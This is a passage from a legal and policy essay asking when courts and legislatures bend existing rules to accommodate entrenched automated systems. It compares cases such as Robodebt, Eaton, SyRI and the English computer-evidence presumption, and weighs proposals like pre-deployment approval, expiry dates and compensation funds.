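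The companies are to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls, the procedures a company uses to check its own conduct, are due by 31 January 2027. Neither deadline has passed, so nobody can yet tell whether the accord will change how companies treat models already in use.

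The safety frameworks leave each company to judge its own compliance, a weakness that outside auditors could correct. But the companies must hire the auditors a month before the standards are due, and without a standard an auditor has little to check a company against. The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties mainly because standards were late. A company could postpone a voluntary commitment more easily, because it would not need a legislature to change the date.

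## What decided whether the law gave way

An AI company can rewrite its own safety promises whenever it likes, but only a court, legislature or agency can change a law, and those bodies have treated similar systems very differently. The table compares the main cases against the four conditions for accommodation: a rule already existed, a system broke or strained it, a change followed in the system's favour, and the stated reasons included the system's scale, reliance on it or the cost of unwinding it. In the last column, "3 + 1" means three conditions fully met and one partly met. The scores involve judgment, and someone else might score several cases a point higher or lower.

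| Case | Rule | Accommodation | Who bore the loss | Unwinding cost | Who decided | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ibanez*, 2011 | Only the current mortgage holder may foreclose | None | Banks and later buyers | Unknown number of house titles | State's highest court | 2 |
| *Eaton*, 2012 | Whoever forecloses needs a link to the debt | Prospective-only ruling | People who had already lost their homes | Unknown number of titles, with no public record to check | State's highest court | 3 + 1 |
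| English computer evidence, 1999 | Prosecutors must show that the computer worked | Burden of proof moved | Defendants, including subpostmasters | No estimate; proof needed in every new case | Parliament | 2 + 2 |
| Robodebt, 2019 | Count wages when the person earned them | None | Government | A$751 million in refunds | Government, by conceding in court | 2 |
| Income apportionment, 2025 | Count wages when the person earned them | Retrospective validation | People with inflated debts, partly compensated | About 19 million hours of work | Parliament | 3 + 1 |
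| Arkansas care formula, 2018 | Give public notice of a new rule | Emergency rule without notice, which a judge blocked | Recipients and applicants | No approved substitute | Legislators' panel and state courts | 3 + 1 |
| Idaho care formula, 2016 | Due process | None in law, but long delay | Participants with low budgets | No acceptable substitute | Federal judge | 2 + 1 |
| Michigan fraud detection, 2022 | Due process | None; the court allowed damages claims | State, if it loses | Claims from up to 40,000 people | State's highest court | 2 |
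| SyRI, 2020 | Right to private life | None | Agencies that lost the tool | Low | Dutch district court | 2 |
| *Loomis*, 2016 | Accurate, individual sentencing | Written cautions | Defendants | Low | State's highest court | 2 + 1 |
| *Ewert*, 2018 | Keep accurate information on prisoners | None | Prison service | Low | Canada's highest court | 2 |
| EU exemption for existing AI, 2026 | High-risk duties | Later cut-off date | People whom exempt systems assess | No estimate | EU legislators | 1 + 1 |
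| British automated decisions, 2025 | No significant decisions by software alone | Permission with safeguards | People whom software assesses | No estimate | Parliament | 2 + 1 |
| Colorado AI law, 2026 | Duty to prevent discrimination | Repeal before it took effect | Applicants for jobs and housing | None yet | State legislature | 1 + 1 |
| AI training on books, 2025 | Copyright | None so far | Anthropic, over pirated copies | Retraining; no estimate | Federal trial judges | 2 |

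No case fully meets all four conditions. *Eaton*, income apportionment and the Arkansas formula come closest. In *Eaton* and the apportionment case, decision-makers faced many past transactions that nobody could easily check. In Arkansas, the state had no approved method to go back to.

### Timing and lock-in

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the best-known explanation of why societies struggle to control technology. Early on, people can control a new technology cheaply but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow", as he wrote in a 1980 passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. He called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its control cost, and thought it was highest for technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital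 spending and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the US space shuttle.

The late half of this dilemma fits income apportionment well, since the agency admitted the error only after it might have affected millions of debts. The early half fits badly because Collingridge was writing about harms that nobody yet understood. In most of these cases, a rule already covered the conduct, and somebody could have checked it without years of experience with the system. Before Robodebt began, officials received advice that it needed new legislation, and the banks in *Ibanez* could have read the foreclosure statute.

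The difficulty of controlling a technology once it is entrenched can be overstated. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that control often catches up. Regulators made manufacturers cut pollution from cars after millions of polluting cars were already on the road. Coal power was at least as entrenched as any software, yet the estimated number of Americans it killed each year fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 as controls tightened. Parson found control hardest when scientists had only just discovered how a technology caused harm, when the harm depended on how people used it, or when the technology, such as artificial intelligence, was too loosely defined for a rule to target.

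But Parson's successes mostly concern future conduct. A power company can fit a filter without working out whom its pollution has already harmed. Australian officials likewise had little trouble when they stopped apportioning wages in 2020, and nearly all the difficulty came from the debts they had already raised.

Software may also make the law harder to change. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, warns that turning rules and procedures into algorithms gives them a new kind of permanence. The paper is about courts where judges work with AI, but its argument applies to agencies too. Somebody has to pay to reprogram the system whenever the law changes. Officials who rely on a program may lose the skill to question it, and people who never see the rules inside it may assume no other rules are possible.

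Programmers also have to settle questions that a statute leaves open. In an experiment by Shay, Hartzog and colleagues, groups of programmers automated the enforcement of the same speed limits. Using the same driving data, programs that followed the letter of the law issued an average of 498 tickets, while those that followed its intent issued an average of 1.5. Once an agency installs one version, drivers and officials may assume it is the law.

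Crootof's theory fits the Australian child support case best. The agency never built the 2018 change into its systems, and the government later asked parliament to reverse it. Income apportionment fits worst, because it lasted for decades mostly as a habit of officials. Arkansas, by contrast, dropped its computer formula three months after readopting it. A practice becomes hard to change when a lot depends on it, and writing it into code is only one way that happens.

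### Standards that come from the organisations themselves

Another group of theories concerns where judges get their idea of what the law requires. The sociologist Lauren Edelman and her co-authors argue that it comes partly from the organisations the law is supposed to regulate, a process they call legal endogeneity. *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (1999) illustrates this with procedures for handling complaints of discrimination at work. The statute was vague about what employers had to do. Some employers set up court-like internal procedures, personnel specialists recommended them, and other employers copied them. Judges then began to treat such procedures as a sign of fairness.

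Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, in *When organizations rule* (2011), tested the theory on a sample of federal discrimination rulings from the 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Judges increasingly inferred that an employer had not discriminated from the existence of a policy or procedure, without asking whether it worked. They did this most when they had to infer the employer's intentions from indirect evidence.

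Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) used the same data in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* and found that employers were much more likely to win when judges reasoned this way. The link was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. These results suggest, but don't prove, that deference decided the cases. A judge who already favours the employer has a reason to mention its complaints procedure, so some of the deference may have come after the judge had decided.

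Legislators sometimes let the companies they regulate write their own rules. California's SB 53, for example, requires a large AI developer to follow a safety framework that the developer wrote. *Ibanez* fits Edelman's theory least well, because the judges refused to let the property bar association's own standard override the statute. But that statute was clear, and the theory is about vague laws. In *Eaton*, where the judges thought the statute ambiguous, the same association helped win protection for past sales.

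Dan Burk, an American law professor, thinks algorithms can change a legal standard even if no judge defers to anyone. His *Algorithmic Fair Use* (2019) considers the filters that online platforms use to remove copyrighted material. If engineers taught a filter to recognise fair use, people would get used to whatever it allowed, and their expectations would gradually change the legal standard the engineers had tried to copy.

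*Algorithmic Legal Metrics* (Burk, 2021) extends the argument to scores that rate people. Some scholars have proposed using personal data to set the standard of care each person owes others. Suppose such a score marks a poor woman as careless. Her insurance premiums rise and she becomes poorer. Research suggests that poverty makes it harder to plan ahead, so she may behave less carefully, and the score will have helped cause the carelessness it reported. Better data would not prevent this. Publishing the formula might make it worse, because people would manage their lives around the score.

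Two of the cases look like what Burk describes. Australia's 2025 Act adopted the officials' arithmetic as a legal formula, and Kansas law allowed community corrections only for people whom a risk tool rated moderate or higher. But legislators made both choices openly, whereas Burk's argument depends on gradual habit. Nobody measured such a habit in any of these cases, nor did anyone measure whether risk tools change how judges understand punishment, as Pruss claims. *Ewert* fits Burk's theory worst, because Canada's prison service had used its tools for years and the judges still asked whether those tools worked for Indigenous prisoners.

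### The defence of legal adaptation

These theories treat a legal change that favours the system as a warning sign, but many lawyers would call it normal. Judges have always applied old rules to new tools, and a rule written for an earlier technology may serve its purpose badly with a newer one.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues generally for relying on old law. Fraud committed with a computer is still fraud, and the law of contracts, negligence and property was never tied to a particular machine. Dickinson describes a cycle, repeated from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which people admire an invention, then fear it, then legislate against it. The resulting laws tend to age badly because legislators cannot predict how the technology will develop. Large companies also shape these laws, since each has a lot to gain while everyone else loses only a little. Dickinson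 would rather let judges develop general principles case by case.

A related argument is that administrative law, the rules that govern public agencies, can accommodate automation without much change. Agencies have long relied on instruments. An inspector who fines a food company for storing food too warm has to show that the thermometer was accurate, but doesn't have to explain how it works. An agency could similarly justify an algorithm by stating its purpose, explaining the main design choices, and testing whether it performs at least as well as the process it replaces. The US Supreme Court has told judges to be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes scientific predictions within its expertise.

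The usual American test for due process can also favor automation. It weighs a person's interest against the risk of error and the cost to the government, so software that makes fewer mistakes at a lower cost should do well. Human officials are not hard to improve on. In one Social Security office, the approval rates of the fifteen most active judges ranged from under 10% to over 90%. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, whom Burk cites as optimists, argue that government by algorithm can be transparent, accurate and efficient. Some defenders of automation accept that accuracy is not enough, and want people to be able to explain their situation to a human being.

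Demanding more of agencies also has drawbacks. Engstrom points out that American law has never required anything close to full transparency from government. New procedures can slow agencies that are already too cautious, and well-funded groups are better placed than ordinary people to exploit those procedures.

The cases support much of this defence. The judges in Idaho, Michigan, The Hague and Ottawa all ruled against automated systems by applying general law, most of it older than the software.

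Judges can reasonably defer to an instrument only if somebody has checked it, but Wisconsin allowed COMPAS scores before anyone had finished a local study, and English courts presume, without seeing any test, that a computer works. Comparing these systems to a thermometer also makes them seem easier to check than they are. A food company can check a thermometer by putting a second one in the same fridge, but a subpostmaster had no other system to check Horizon against.

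Dickinson's argument also counts against some accommodations. He values general law partly because it applies to everyone, whether or not they have political favour. By this reasoning, Australia's 2025 Act, a special law that protects the government from a general rule, is harder to defend than *Ibanez*.

### Evidence that would separate adaptation from surrender

A change in the law can be an improvement even if an entrenched system prompted it. Markou (2026) suggests one way to judge such changes in *Engineered Autopoiesis*. He criticises proposals to replace legal uncertainty with instant computer predictions, and argues that law has to remain open to challenge and revision. Slow procedures and written reasons help keep it open, so he does not regard them as mere inefficiency.

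By that standard, the English presumption does badly, because most defendants cannot get the evidence they need to challenge a computer's output. Income apportionment does somewhat better because people can still sue under general law, though few will sue over a debt of A$810. Markou's argument is theoretical, and he gives no measure of how open to challenge a legal system has to be.

A more practical check is whether decision-makers would have chosen the same rule for a system that nobody was using yet. The EU's exemption clearly fails, since a company that launches an identical program after the cut-off date must comply. *Eaton* fails too, because the judges would not allow future sales of the kind they protected. Income apportionment partly passes, because in 2020 parliament had already allowed the agency to spread new wages over several fortnights, for reasons unrelated to the old debts.

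A rule can pass this check and still be bad. The English presumption treats new and old computers alike, but it makes it hard for innocent people to defend themselves. It also matters whether something else now serves the old rule's purpose. Parliament repealed section 69 without adopting any of the alternatives that experts had proposed. In *Eaton*, by contrast, the judges gave lenders a simple way to prove their authority in future.

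Decision-makers should also have evidence of the disruption they say they are avoiding. Australian officials recalculated a sample of debts and published the results, which are the best evidence in any of these cases of how disruptive unwinding would be. The Massachusetts judges relied on warnings from lenders and their allies, whereas Judge Rita Lin looked for evidence of disruption in the Anthropic case and found none. If the Massachusetts court had asked for a sample of past foreclosures, it might have learned that the problem was enormous or that most lenders could show a link to the debt. Either result would have made its exception easier to judge.

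### Factors that seem to matter

Judges and legislators hesitate when a ruling would reopen many past decisions, but the work needed to check each decision is a better predictor of whether the law gives way than the number of decisions. Australia could trace and refund the Robodebt debts, but it would have had to check each apportioned debt by hand. *Ibanez* fits this pattern worst, because the judges enforced the statute even though their ruling put an unknown number of titles in doubt.

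People who stand to lose also do better if they are organised. Krieger and colleagues cite the legal scholar Marc Galanter's argument that parties who go to court repeatedly, and have money and expertise, do better than people who go once. In *Eaton*, property lawyers and a federal agency both argued for protecting past sales, while the former homeowners were scattered across the state. A trade union and civil rights groups organised the challenge to SyRI and won. *Ewert* fits this pattern least well, because a man serving two life sentences defeated the national prison service. A legal right let him make the service answer him, which he could not have done in a legislature.

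Visible harm attracts opposition. Robodebt demanded money from people who owed nothing, and many of them knew the demands were wrong. Apportionment errors were usually small and hidden in debts that were otherwise real, so few people noticed them. The English presumption fits this pattern least well. The harm from the Horizon convictions was visible and Parliament quashed them, but it left in place the presumption that had helped to produce them.

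Software updates may make a system easier to correct, but they cannot repair past decisions, and Australia still needed a statute to deal with the child care subsidies it had already paid. Ease of correction explains Idaho's case worst, even for future decisions, because the state kept its formula for years after losing in court, although the programme was small and involved no machinery that was hard to replace.

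The clearest difference was between courts and legislatures. All five changes in the table that legislatures made on their own favoured the systems. Courts alone resolved seven disputes and ruled against the system in all but two, *Eaton* and *Loomis*. Judges have to apply the existing statute, whereas legislators can replace it and are easier to lobby.

The pattern partly reflects which cases get noticed. A legislature that decides to leave a rule alone usually passes nothing, so there is seldom a statute to study. The case that fits the pattern least well is the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024, in which Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions at once, which no court could have done without hearing each appeal.

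In court cases, the clarity of the old rule seems to matter more than any of these factors, as the contrast between *Ibanez* and *Eaton* suggests. Clarity gives less protection against a legislature, since Australia's parliament validated apportionment even for years when the law had clearly forbidden it.

### Proposals for rules that last

Collingridge advised choosing technologies that are easy to abandon and keeping alternatives available. Parson would have regulators act earlier, on weaker evidence, with controls they can tighten or loosen as they learn. He also wants to give technical bodies more authority, and accepts that this raises problems of democratic accountability. Several more specific proposals follow from these ideas, and the evidence for them varies a good deal.

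**Approval before deployment.** A regulator would have to approve a system before anyone could use it, as regulators approve new medicines. Legal problems would then be confronted before there was anything to undo. The most encouraging evidence comes from civil aviation and nuclear power, where Parson attributes a good safety record to precautions built into equipment, procedures and training. But those industries, unlike benefit software, have a limited number of expert operators and a danger that everybody recognises. Dickinson objects that early rules can freeze immature designs and protect established companies, and Engstrom doubts that legislators will adopt licensing for most government algorithms.

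Approval can also entrench a system, as it did in Arkansas, where the terms of federal approval ruled out a return to the nurses' judgment. Officials went ahead with Robodebt despite legal advice, so an approval process would have helped only if somebody outside the agency could have refused.

A law or permit could expire after a few years unless somebody renewed it, which would force a review and put the burden on the system's defenders. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh has suggested replacing AI judges every three years so that they keep up with changing values. In none of the cases did an expiry date remove a system, and the record on deadlines is discouraging. Idaho missed one deadline after another because it had no substitute, and the EU moved its deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems six days before it arrived.

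Setting an expiry date for a system's exemption might work better than setting one for the system itself. The EU's AI Act ends the exemption for existing systems meant for public authorities in August 2030, but sets no end date for those sold to private companies. Legislators could have given both the same date. Whether the 2030 date will hold won't be clear until it is close, but it at least gives public authorities a reason not to treat the exemption as permanent.

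In a staged release, the operator would start with a small group and expand only if the results were good. Biologists did something similar in the 1970s, when they paused experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, assessed the danger, and resumed under stricter laboratory rules. No disaster followed, which Parson acknowledges might mean either that the precautions worked or that the scientists were lucky. The research was also unusually easy to pause because governments paid for much of it.

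SyRI's pilots ran for years and led to a law authorising the system, which shows the risk of running trials with no set end. A staged release needs a result, written down beforehand, that would stop it, because otherwise each stage gives more people a reason to continue.

**Alternatives in reserve.** The evidence better supports Collingridge's advice to keep options open. The Pentagon could replace Claude within months because other companies sold comparable models, whereas Idaho and Arkansas had no approved substitute. The main objection is the cost of keeping a second system ready, especially for a small programme. Agencies could reduce that cost by keeping a manual procedure that staff still know how to use and ensuring that federal approval covers the procedure.

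So that decisions could be reversed, the agency would record which method it used for each one and keep the data behind it. The two Australian averaging schemes are close to a natural experiment, because the same agency ran both but had usable records only for Robodebt.

Records could have saved only part of the work, though. Marking the apportioned debts could have saved up to 6.6 million of the estimated 19 million hours, which was the time needed to investigate each debt. The remaining hours were for recalculating the debts, which would have been quicker only if the agency had also kept evidence of the days people worked. People affected by a decision also need access to the records, which the Horizon defendants lacked.

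The operator of a system could pay into a compensation fund before using it, and people the system harmed could claim from the fund without suing. None of the cases had such a fund, so the evidence comes from payments that governments and companies made after the harm. *Bauserman*, the Michigan case, suggests that judges can apply a rule to past events more easily when the remedy is money. A fund in Massachusetts might have let the *Eaton* judges compensate former owners while leaving later buyers in their homes.

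The Australian resolution scheme shows how compensation can go wrong, because its payments don't depend on the size of the error and officials expected most affected people not to apply. If payments are low and few people claim, it may be cheaper for an operator to break the rule and compensate people than to obey it. A fund would need to charge operators according to the harm they cause, which requires records good enough to measure that harm.
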